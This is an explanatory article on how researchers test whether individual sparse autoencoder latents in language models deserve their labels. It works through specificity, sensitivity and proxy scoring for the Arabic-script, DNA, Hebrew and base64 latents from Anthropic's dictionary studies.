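# In-depth investigations of single sparse autoencoder latents

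## What a latent is and what an investigation of one must show

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a weighted sum of many learned directions. A latent is one of these directions together with the rule that computes its weight on a given piece of text. Many papers call it a "feature". The latents from one training run form a dictionary, and dictionaries for language models hold from hundreds to tens of millions of latents. Researchers have published detailed studies of a handful of latents, describing what text activates each one and how it then affects the model's output.

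Anthropic, an AI company, published the two best-known sets of such studies. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and a few other contexts in a very small model built for the purpose. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) examined latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of that year, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Both models are now old, but later work still relies on the checks that these papers developed.

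### Why researchers looked past neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or sometimes single bytes. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses the last of these lists to score every possible next token. In one kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), each number is the output of one neuron. The simplest neurons compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Such a neuron is either inactive on a token or active to some degree, so the obvious way to learn what it represents is to look at the tokens on which it is active.

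It is often unclear what a single neuron represents, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so its activation alone doesn't show which of these the text contains. A neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

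The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a layer with 512 neurons can represent far more than 512 properties of text because each property has its own combination of neurons rather than a single neuron. These combinations overlap, but this does little harm as long as few properties are present at once. For example, a token in a Korean sentence is rarely also in an HTTP request. If the hypothesis is right, the layer still contains information about each property. Recovering several thousand values from 512 numbers is ordinarily hopeless, but it becomes possible when nearly all the values are zero, which is why the dictionary has to be sparse as well as large.

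Bricken and colleagues first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still responded to unrelated things. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and text comes in four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because it gives the lower loss.

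The remaining options were methods that work on an already trained model. The team deliberately chose a weak one, the sparse autoencoder. More exact algorithms for sparse recovery might extract properties that the model itself cannot use, whereas a sparse autoencoder has much the same architecture as an MLP layer and should have similar powers. It can also be trained on billions of examples.

Researchers now dispute the case against neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. It counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimated that roughly 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function.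 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar view of another Qwen model, but granted that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it, and found two unrelated contributions at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

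These results weaken the argument that one needs a dictionary. But they come mostly from much larger models and partly address a different question, so they do not change the finding that the citations-and-Korean neuron responds to both kinds of text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its earlier aim of breaking whole models into components. Whether a particular latent deserves its label is a separate question, which researchers can still test.

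### The decomposition

Write the outputs of all the neurons in a layer, on one token, as a vector x with one entry per neuron. The dictionary approximates it as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, a vector of length 1 that also has one entry per neuron. The number fᵢ(x) is the latent's activation on this token, which is zero or positive. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every token. The sum runs over the whole dictionary, but nearly all its terms are zero.

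One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the activations:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

The weights wᵢ and the constant cᵢ are specific to the latent, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The other half, the decoder, adds up the directions to produce the rebuilt vector x̂. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = (1/n) ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

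The first term is the mean squared error of the reconstruction, where n is the number of neurons. The second term grows with the total activity of the latents, and λ sets how strongly that activity is penalized. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use every latent on every token, and we would have little reason to expect any single latent to mean anything.

A layer with three neurons and a dictionary of five latents is enough to show the arithmetic (the activations and directions are invented). Let b = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and let two of the latents have the directions d₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). On some token the neurons output x = (3.5, 5.7, 2.4). The encoder yields f₁ = 5 and f₂ = 2, while the sums for the other three latents come out negative and become zero. The rebuilt vector is then

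(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.5, 5.7, 2.1)

This reconstruction is off by 0.3 on the third neuron, so the mean squared error is 0.09 / 3 = 0.03. With λ at 0.004, the value Bricken and colleagues used for their main series of dictionaries, the activity term adds 0.004 × 7 = 0.028, which brings the loss to 0.058. The first latent accounts for 4.0 of the second neuron's output of 5.7, and the second latent accounts for 1.2, a split that nobody could read from the neuron's output alone.

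Templeton and colleagues let the directions vary in length and multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise training could have lowered the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. In both versions, neither term of the loss uses the model's next-token predictions. If a latent has a sensible effect on those predictions, that is separate evidence about the latent, because the autoencoder wasn't trained to produce that effect.

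### The two models and their dictionaries

The 2023 model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. One attention block, which moves information between tokens, feeds one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, and trained their autoencoders on the neurons' outputs for 8 billion tokens. The small size was partly for convenience, because with no further layers between the MLP layer and the output, a latent's effect on the score of each next token is approximately linear and can nearly be read off the weights. The team also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random starting weights, to see whether the same latents would appear again.

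Claude 3 Sonnet, released in March 2024, was Anthropic's mid-sized production model, and its size has not been disclosed. Templeton and colleagues took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, rather than from the neurons. The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to. It is narrower than an MLP layer, so training the autoencoder takes less compute, and the team expected to find abstract concepts at that depth. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token. The reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance, so the dictionary may have missed up to 35%.

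| Dictionary | Model | Latents | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/1 | One-layer transformer | 4,096 | 168 (about 4%) |
| 1M | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% |
| 4M | Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% |
| 34M | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% |

A latent is dead if it never becomes active on a large sample of text, which was 100 million examples for the small model and 10 million tokens for Sonnet. By this measure, the largest dictionary had only about 12 million working latents.

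Each latent has an identifier that gives its dictionary and its number in that dictionary. A/1/3450, the Arabic-script latent, is number 3450 in dictionary run 1 on transformer A. Identifiers from the second transformer start with B, and A/neurons/489 is an ordinary neuron. The Sonnet identifiers have no letter because there is only one model. They start with the size of the dictionary, as in 34M/31164353, the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

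### Why the strongest examples are not enough

A quick way to label a latent is to collect the passages that activate it most and look for what they share. People had labelled neurons this way for years when Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, how misleading the method can be. They found the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT, a 2018 language model, in each of four text collections. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported a historical event. Its top sentences from novels fitted neither description, and several had characters pulling things out of coats and briefcases.

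Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, among the neurons they checked. They also tested random directions in the same space. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore almost no evidence that a direction is special. Part of the reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other.

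A second problem is that a neuron can appear to have one meaning when it activates strongly but respond to several other things when it activates weakly. Bricken and colleagues report that many neurons do this, so when they compared latents with neurons, they drew examples evenly from the whole range of activation.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a study of ten neurons in InceptionV1, was an earlier model for this kind of care. The strongest images for one of these neurons include many clocks, so a reader of top examples might well have called it a clock detector. Cammarata sampled more than 800 images from every level of activation and labelled them by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The team also used a technique from visual neuroscience, drawing artificial curves of varying angle and radius and recording the neurons' responses.

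The curve study also split "this neuron detects curves" into four claims. Causality meant that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves. Generality meant that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures, and purity meant that it has no second, unrelated function. Family meant that the ten neurons together cover all orientations. *Towards Monosemanticity* cites the first three as closely related to its own criteria. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the same network and reports additional curve detectors that fill gaps among the known ones.

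### Five claims, later two

For each latent that they examined closely, Bricken and colleagues set out to establish five things:

1. When the latent is active, the context in its label is usually present (specificity).
2. When the context is present, the latent is usually active (sensitivity).
3. The latent has an appropriate effect on what the model predicts next.
4. The latent does not correspond to any single neuron.
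5. A similar latent appears when one trains a dictionary on a different model.

The claims can fail separately. A latent that was active on one Arabic word and nothing else would be perfectly specific but almost useless as a detector of Arabic. The third claim is needed because a latent could pass the first two tests and still only mirror a pattern in the training text that the model doesn't use. If the fourth failed, the dictionary would have added nothing to what was already visible in the neurons. Testing the fifth helps rule out latents that are accidents of one training run. Bricken and colleagues put most of their effort into specificity because they reasoned that a latent active only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way.

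Templeton and colleagues kept two of the five for their closely studied latents: specificity, and influence on behaviour, which they tested by clamping the latent to an artificial value while the model ran. They left out sensitivity because measuring it takes an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and they had no good way to produce one for anything more abstract than an alphabet. They compared latents with neurons in a survey of a random sample of latents, instead of requiring each case to pass the comparison. The omission of sensitivity matters most to anyone who wants to use a latent as an alarm, because a latent can be active only when the concept is present, and steer the model in the expected direction, and still miss most of the occasions when the concept comes up.

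Both teams also acknowledged choosing latents that were convenient to study. Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 (a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters) all have fixed character sets, so a short formula can score how likely a string is to belong to one of them without reference to the latent. Bricken and colleagues call their latents "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", and give text about fantasy games as an example for which no simple formula exists. The studies are an existence proof, and a pass rate among such latents would be a poor guide to the other 4,000 or so in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues had no formula for the Golden Gate Bridge, so they used another language model to rate how well each passage matched the label. To make those ratings more reliable, they chose four latents with straightforward meanings: the bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and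 transit infrastructure.

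## Specificity: the Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues measured specificity as the probability P(context | f > 0), where f is the latent's activation on a token. Machine-learning researchers usually call this quantity precision. In medicine, specificity means the share of healthy people who test negative, a measure that would be uninformative here because the contexts are so rare. Suppose a context accounts for one token in a thousand and a latent is active on a random 1% of all tokens. The latent's specificity in the medical sense would be 99%, because it is inactive on 99% of the tokens outside the context, but only one in a thousand of its active tokens would belong to the context.

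Measuring specificity requires knowing, for every token, whether the context is present. Labelling by hand is impractical when the context is rare and the sample runs to millions of tokens. The team therefore wrote a scoring formula, which they call a proxy, for each context.

### Building the proxy

The proxy gives a string s the score

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

The numerator is the probability of the string in text from the context, and the denominator is its probability in the training text as a whole. A positive score means the string is more likely in the context than in general. Bricken and colleagues chose a logarithm because latents in this model have a roughly linear effect on the next-token scores, which are log-probabilities up to a constant. They expected this linear effect to push latents towards tracking log-likelihoods.

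They estimated P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in s. This treats the tokens as independent, which they are not in real text, but it is easy to compute.

P(s | base64) is modeled with a random string over the 64 permitted characters (upper- and lower-case letters, digits, + and /). Each permitted character has probability 1/64, and any other character has probability 10⁻¹⁰. The probability of the string is the product of its characters' probabilities. The DNA model works the same way, with the letters A, T, C and G at 1/4 each.

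The denominator prevents ordinary words from counting as base64. The word "the" contains only permitted characters, so its probability under the base64 model is (1/64)³, or about 0.000004. If "the" made up 3% of all tokens, its score would be about −9.

A latent's activation on a token can also depend on the preceding tokens. For example, an Arabic latent might be more active near the end of a long Arabic passage than at the start. The proxy therefore scores several strings that end at the token but start at different earlier points, and keeps the highest score.

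As an illustration, take the text seq:CATGG and assume that the tokenizer splits it into seq:, CAT and GG. Assume that CAT makes up one token in 100,000 of the training text and that the other two make up one in a million each. Characters outside the DNA alphabet get the same 10⁻¹⁰ as in the base64 model. The scores for the last token, in natural logarithms, are:

| String ending at GG | P(s \| DNA) | P(s) | Score |
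|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 1/16 | 10⁻⁶ | 11.0 |
| CATGG | 1/1,024 | 10⁻¹¹ | 18.4 |
| seq:CATGG | about 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻¹⁷ | −59.9 |

The proxy keeps 18.4. Including "CAT" raises the score because "CAT" is much more likely in DNA than in general text. Including "seq:" sharply lowers it because none of its four characters occurs in the DNA alphabet.

On the same assumptions, CAT alone would score about 7.4, even in an article about CAT scans. To avoid such mistakes, Bricken and colleagues applied the DNA proxy only to groups of at least two tokens. The scores then formed two fairly distinct clusters, so they counted every positive score as DNA, whatever its size.

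Scripts allow a simpler method. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps the letters of most scripts in blocks of their own, so it is easy to check whether a character is Arabic. To use this, the team rewrote the numerator with Bayes' rule:

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) × P(s) / P(Arabic)

Dividing by P(s) leaves P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The token frequencies cancel, so there is no need to model how Arabic words are spelled. P(Arabic | s) is 1 if every character of s lies in an Arabic block, such as U+0600 to U+06FF, and 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. The team estimated P(Arabic) from a random sample of the training text. For complete characters, the Arabic proxy is in effect a yes-or-no test: if P(Arabic) is 0.13%, the share they report for Arabic script, an all-Arabic string scores 6.6 and any other string scores −16.4.

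Tokens that contain only part of a character need separate treatment. For example, the letter ث takes two bytes in UTF-8, the usual text encoding, and the tokenizer splits it into two tokens, \xd8 and \xab. When s is a single fragment like this, P(Arabic | s) is the fraction of its occurrences in a random sample that belong to Arabic script. The byte \xab alone is poor evidence of Arabic because it also occurs in the characters of many other scripts. But \xd8\xab is a complete Arabic letter, and the proxy keeps the highest score over strings ending at \xab, so this \xab token counts as Arabic.

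Taking the highest score does not help with spaces and punctuation. Every string that ends at a space contains that space, which lies outside the Arabic blocks, so a space between two Arabic words always counts as non-Arabic.

### How specific the latent is

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, so it is about 620 times as common among the latent's active tokens as among the training tokens overall. The ratio would reach its maximum, about 770, if all the active tokens were Arabic.

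The share of tokens scored as Arabic is 98% when the activation is above 5 but only 25% when the latent is barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, but it means the proxy scores three in four of these tokens as something other than Arabic. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss this. Barely active tokens can make up at most about a quarter of all active tokens, since otherwise they alone would push the overall non-Arabic share above 19%.

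The latent activates on text in languages including Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. When the tokenizer splits a letter into pieces, the latent typically activates only on the last piece. It also doesn't activate on some complete Arabic tokens. These misses lower its sensitivity but not its specificity.

### Why weak activations are less reliable

*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the 2023 study as a chapter, gives three possible explanations for the weak activations on other text.

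One explanation is that the proxy is wrong. It misses spaces and punctuation inside Arabic passages, and odd tokenization causes further errors. In one published example, the latent is active on a newline character, which gets a low score because it lies outside the Arabic blocks. To the extent that this is true, the actual specificity is higher than 81%.

Another explanation is that the model itself is uncertain. If a latent's activation grows with the model's confidence that the text is Arabic, weak activations should often be wrong, just as most events that a forecaster gives a 25% chance should not happen. The model could plausibly fail to recognize a script because it is very weak and often has to identify the script from fragments of characters. If this explanation is right, the rise from 25% to 98% is roughly what one would hope to see.

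The last explanation is that the autoencoder is imperfect. If the model represents more properties than the dictionary has latents, the properties without a latent may appear as weak activations of many others. Bricken also suggests that a latent's direction might be slightly off from the ideal one, which would make its weak activations inconsistent. When the team rated a random sample of latents by hand, many fitted their interpretation over the whole range of activation. Others fitted it only over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that.

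The second transformer's most similar latent, B/1/1334, is more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1. Both transformers had the same training data and were tested with the same proxy, so errors in the proxy probably don't explain all of A/1/3450's activity outside Arabic script. Some of it seems to come from the particular model or dictionary. This isn't conclusive, because B/1/1334 might be inactive on the spaces and newlines where the proxy is wrong.

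Bricken and colleagues did not work out how much each explanation contributes. They argued instead that the weak activations matter less, whatever their cause.

### Weighting activations by their size

To support this, they borrowed a plot from *Curve Detectors*. An ordinary histogram shows how often each level of activation occurs. The curve neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, and its strong activations are too rare to show up in such a histogram, which makes curves look unimportant. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied the frequency of each level by the level itself to get its contribution to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

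A simplified version of the Arabic case shows how much weighting by activation can change the result. Suppose the latent has 100 active tokens, 23 with an activation of 0.5 and 77 with an activation of 6 (these numbers are invented). If 25% of the weak group and 98% of the strong group are Arabic, then 81% of the active tokens are Arabic, as in the real data. The total activation is 23 × 0.5 + 77 × 6 = 473.5, and about 456 of that, or 96%, comes from Arabic tokens. Bricken and colleagues made the plot for the real latent and found that most of its total activation comes from Arabic script.

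Weighting by size makes sense only if larger activations have larger effects. There is a strong case that they do in the one-layer model, because the path from the latent to the next-token scores is linear except for layer normalization, which rescales the activations to a standard size. Doubling the activation therefore roughly doubles the latent's effect on each score.

Deeper models have further layers after the latent, and these are nonlinear. For example, an attention head might focus on a token once a latent's activation there passed some low threshold, and change little if the activation rose further. A weak activation would then matter almost as much as a strong one. Bricken and colleagues offer only heuristic reasons for discounting weak activations in such models, such as the many linear paths through a transformer, and they concede that these reasons are not conclusive. The weak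 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent are therefore harder to dismiss, because it comes from a much larger model.

There is better evidence that strong activations are more reliable in deeper models, though reliability is separate from effect. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied directions that represent labelled concepts in several image and text models. The directions came from various methods and were not specifically SAE latents. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept had activations above the 98th percentile for images without it, but most images containing the concept had at least one such token. Using only the strongest activations improved detection by up to 14 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision with the share of cases found. Including activations beyond the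 top 5–10% made detection worse.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute this pattern to attention heads that read a concept from some tokens and write it to others. Each pass multiplies the differences in activation, and under certain conditions the differences among the strongest activations grow fastest. The effect builds up over many layers, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak activations of A/1/3450, which has only one attention block before it.

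When a latent is used as a detector, counts matter more than weighted totals. If an auditor flagged every token on which A/1/3450 was active, the proxy would score about a fifth of the flagged tokens as non-Arabic. Flagging only tokens with activations above 5 would reduce this share to 2%, but would miss any Arabic token with a weaker activation.

Most latents have no proxy for this calculation. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a test that needs neither a proxy nor a label. The tester gives a language model several passages from the same tenth of a latent's activation distribution, along with one on which the latent is inactive, and asks which passage doesn't belong. The model's accuracy in each tenth shows how far down the activation range the passages still have something recognizable in common.

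### Which readings remain possible

Bricken and colleagues largely ruled out a mix of unrelated meanings, like that of the citations-and-Korean neuron, in the strong activations of A/1/3450. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the text but accounts for 98% of these activations. A second, unrelated meaning would have to fit into the other 2% or into the weak activations, and the team accepts that its dictionary may contain some polysemanticity at low activations.

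Specificity is much weaker evidence about which of several related things a latent represents. A latent active only on Farsi, or only on religious texts in Arabic, would also be perfectly specific to Arabic script. The examples in Urdu and Arabic rule out the Farsi-only reading, but they do not show whether the latent depends on the letters or on the languages that use them, because the two nearly always occur together in ordinary text.

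Separating the script from the language requires text that pairs a language with a script it doesn't normally use, such as Arabic in Latin letters or English names in Arabic letters. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses Serbian, which has both a Latin and a Cyrillic alphabet with an exact conversion between them, so the script can change while the wording and meaning stay the same. It points out that Hindi and Urdu, though closely related and written in different scripts, are less suitable because their vocabularies differ and there is no clean mapping between their scripts.

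*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared the same Hindi text in its native script, in Latin letters with diacritics, and in plain ASCII. The three versions activated largely different sets of language-associated neurons and SAE latents. Across the languages tested, the overlap between native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, except in Spanish, which already uses the Latin alphabet. This makes the script interpretation of A/1/3450 more plausible. However, the result concerns whole sets of units in multilingual models, and a single latent in a one-layer model could behave differently.

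Byte patterns are even harder to separate from script. In UTF-8, a character belongs to the main Arabic block exactly when its first byte is \xd8, \xd9, \xda or \xdb. A latent that detected characters starting with one of these bytes would be active on the same tokens as a latent that detected letters from that block, so no text could distinguish them. For a model that receives many of these letters as separate bytes, there may be no real difference. The figures are evidence against a simpler reading, that the latent responds to particular final bytes, such as \xab, wherever they occur. Those bytes also end characters in many other scripts, so the strongest activations of such a latent would not be 98% Arabic. When A/1/3450 is active on the last byte of a split letter, its activation presumably also depends on the previous byte, which the model can use only through its attention block.

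## Sensitivity: the DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents

Sensitivity is the probability P(f > 0 | context), the share of tokens in the labelled context on which the latent is active. Machine-learning researchers call it recall. Specificity is the reverse, P(context | f > 0), and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(f > 0 | context) = P(context | f > 0) × P(f > 0) / P(context)

The Arabic latent A/1/3450 has a specificity of 81%, and Arabic script makes up 0.13% of tokens, so the latent's sensitivity depends on how often it is active. If it were active on 0.1% of tokens, its sensitivity would be 0.81 × 0.001 / 0.0013, or 62%. If it were active on only 0.02% of tokens, with the same specificity, its sensitivity would be 12%. Conversely, a latent that was active on every Arabic token, and on 1% of all tokens, would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of only 13%.

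### What the correlations measure

Bricken and colleagues measured how well each latent matched its proxy by computing the Pearson correlation between the latent's activation and the proxy's score. They described this as a joint measure of sensitivity and specificity. The correlation was 0.80 for the DNA latent (A/1/2937), for which they reduced the proxy to yes or no. It was 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew (A/1/416) and 0.38 for base64 (A/1/2357).

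Several unrelated things can lower such a correlation. If the latent and the proxy both give only yes or no, and the context is rare, the correlation is approximately

√(specificity × sensitivity)

Missed tokens and false alarms therefore lower it in the same way, so the number alone can't distinguish them. With a specificity of 81% and the illustrative sensitivity of 62%, it would be 0.71.

Real activations also vary in size. If a latent is active on exactly the tokens that a yes-or-no proxy flags, and its activations on those tokens have mean m and standard deviation s, the correlation is about m / √(m² + s²), which is again 0.71 when s equals m. Errors in the proxy lower the correlation further, so a low value need not mean a bad latent.

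A high correlation is more informative, because false alarms and uneven activations can only reduce it. For a rare context and a yes-or-no proxy, the correlation therefore cannot rise much above the square root of the sensitivity. The DNA latent's correlation of 0.80 implies that it is active on at least about 64% of the tokens its proxy counts as DNA. The Arabic proxy is also yes-or-no, so a correlation of 0.74 implies a sensitivity of at least 55%, which rules out the lower of the two activity rates assumed above. The same calculation gives minimums of only 30% for Hebrew and 14% for base64. These are too low to be very informative, so one has to look at the tokens where the latent and its proxy disagree.

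### Where latent and proxy disagree

The examples that Bricken and colleagues published have several different causes:

| Text | Proxy | Main latent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGG AGT | Not DNA | Active | The proxy's alphabet has no space |
| '- in 5'-TCT | Not DNA | Active | DNA is about to follow |
| Start of a DNA sequence | DNA | Inactive | The latent starts late |
| Spaces and punctuation in Hebrew | Not Hebrew | Active | These characters lie outside the Hebrew blocks |
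| \xd7, the first byte of most Hebrew characters | Hebrew | Probably inactive | A/1/1016 is active instead |
| The Arabic prefix "al-" | Arabic | Inactive | A/1/3134 is active instead |
| Hexadecimal strings | Base64 | Mostly inactive | The proxy is too broad, and A/1/3817 is active instead |

The DNA latent responds to long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA, but at lower activations the proxy classified many active tokens as not DNA. The team sampled text at four levels of activation, including zero, and read the cases where the latent and the proxy disagreed. In all but two, the latent's activity indicated DNA in a form that the proxy's strict alphabet excludes.

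A single space is enough to cause this. Suppose TGG and AGT are each a single token, and each makes up one token in a million. The string TGGAGT then scores 19.3. Adding a space between them multiplies the string's probability under the DNA model by 10⁻¹⁰, which lowers the score to −3.7 if the space is part of the second token.

The prefix 5'- conventionally marks the end at which a DNA sequence starts. The latent is active on the prefix's last characters, although they are not DNA. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed, so the early activation is useful to the model.

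In the sampled case where the proxy flagged DNA but the latent was inactive, the text was DNA, and the latent became active on the next token. Bricken and colleagues note that the latent may stay inactive for the first few tokens of a sequence. No other latent catches these misses, because A/1/2937 is the only one in its dictionary devoted to DNA. A likely reason for the delay is that a token such as CAT is weak evidence of DNA until more of the sequence has appeared. The delay hardly matters for finding documents that contain DNA, but it would matter to someone who needed a warning on the first token.

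For Hebrew, much of the disagreement probably comes from how the tokenizer splits characters. A/1/416 is highly specific to Hebrew when strongly active, though it is weakly active on some other text, especially in other non-Latin scripts. A second latent, A/1/1016, is active on the byte \xd7 and raises the probability of the bytes that complete a Hebrew character. If the tokenizer split every Hebrew letter in two, and A/1/416 were active only on the second half, its sensitivity would be 50% and its correlation with the proxy at most about 0.71. The further drop from 0.71 to 0.55 would need another explanation, such as uneven activations or the spaces inside Hebrew passages.

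The base64 proxy accepts too much, the opposite fault from the DNA proxy. Every hexadecimal digit is also a permitted base64 character, so the base64 model gives 9F3A the same probability as qZ7w, (1/64)⁴. Both strings are unusual in ordinary text and can get a positive score. Bricken and colleagues believe this breadth is the main reason for the correlation of 0.38. If it were the only reason, and the latent were a perfect yes-or-no detector, only one in seven of the tokens the proxy flagged would be real base64. The true share could be higher, because the correlation is also lowered by the latent's uneven activations and by its gaps on single digits, which another base64 latent covers.

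The Arabic latent, A/1/3450, is the clearest case of a latent whose gaps another latent fills. In the random examples, it is inactive on five occurrences of "ال", Arabic for "the". A/1/3134, also specific to Arabic script, is active in exactly those places. A third latent, A/1/3399, is active on the first token of a letter split across tokens, where A/1/3450 is usually inactive.

### When the explanation becomes an excuse

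These explanations are all plausible, but the researchers chose them after seeing where the latent was active. Someone determined to keep a label can always say that the proxy is wrong, that another latent covers the cases this one misses, or that the label needs a small adjustment. If every disagreement is explained in one of these ways, no result can count against the label.

The space in TGG AGT can safely be counted as DNA, because people write DNA in groups of three letters regardless of what the latent does. Counting the activation on the prefix 5'- as correct is less safe, because it requires changing the label from "DNA" to "DNA, or text that DNA is about to follow". The ablation supports this change, but the new label also covers other text, such as the words "forward primer:" before a sequence. If the latent is inactive on those words, they now count as misses, so widening a label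 to remove false alarms means the misses have to be counted again.

One could easily test the hexadecimal explanation by removing all strings that fit a hexadecimal model better than the base64 model and recalculating the correlation. This would remove 9F3A, for example, because its probability under the hexadecimal model is (1/16)⁴, which is 256 times its probability under the base64 model. A rise in the correlation from 0.38 to 0.7 would largely confirm the explanation, while a rise to 0.42 would leave most of the gap unexplained. Bricken and colleagues had found a hexadecimal proxy of this kind helpful but did not use it in the paper.

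With "al-", the proxy was right and A/1/3450 missed the tokens. The companion latent shows that the dictionary still represents the script there, but an auditor who monitors only A/1/3450 will still miss those tokens. Companions are also easy to find by accident, because in a dictionary with thousands of latents, some latent will be active on almost any missed token. The companion must therefore itself be specific to the context.

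Anthropic researchers tested the companion explanation more stringently in July 2024, in an update on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They returned to the latents that Templeton and colleagues had studied closely in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for relevance to each concept on a scale from 0 to 10. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely in the snippets to provide enough data. The latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive in most snippets about their concepts, even though a single active token would have counted as a detection. For example, the brain-science latent was inactive throughout a passage on nerve growth in the central nervous system, and the tourist-attraction latent was inactive throughout one on Angkor Wat.

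Other latents covered some of the examples that the original latents missed. One tended to be active near the word "brain", often where the original latent was not. But even with many latents combined, the team could not account for every clear instance of a concept. Some of the most sensitive latents were also less specific. For example, the latent that responded to the most brain-science snippets seemed to represent experimental methods in studies of human subjects. The team said that, in the worst case, the dictionary fails to capture part of what the model represents about these topics.

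Reading the disagreements also cannot reveal text that the latent and the proxy both miss. The DNA proxy accepts only capital letters, and the latent responds to strings of capitals, but some databases write parts of a DNA sequence in lower case. If the latent is inactive on those parts, both miss this DNA, so it never appears among the disagreements.

For an independent check, someone would need to write a definition of the context before looking at the activations. People who cannot see the activations would then label new text, which must include passages that neither the latent nor the old proxy flagged. To claim that several latents together cover the context, researchers should name them beforehand and report the specificity of the whole group, since adding latents can only raise sensitivity.

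A latent can look insensitive only because its label is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes one that the public website Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label did not activate the latent at all. The revised label named the programming language Dart and objects such as package:flutter, and new text written from it activated the latent strongly.

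But proxy error cannot explain every miss. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and recorded when each was present, so they needed no proxy. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder with 4,096 latents and tested each latent as a detector of the direction it matched best. The best kind reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 out of 1, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974. The synthetic data suited sparse autoencoders unusually well, because every property was a direction. But some of the errors may have occurred because the dictionary was deliberately too small to give each direction its own latent, as is probably the case for real language models.

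### Measurements across many latents

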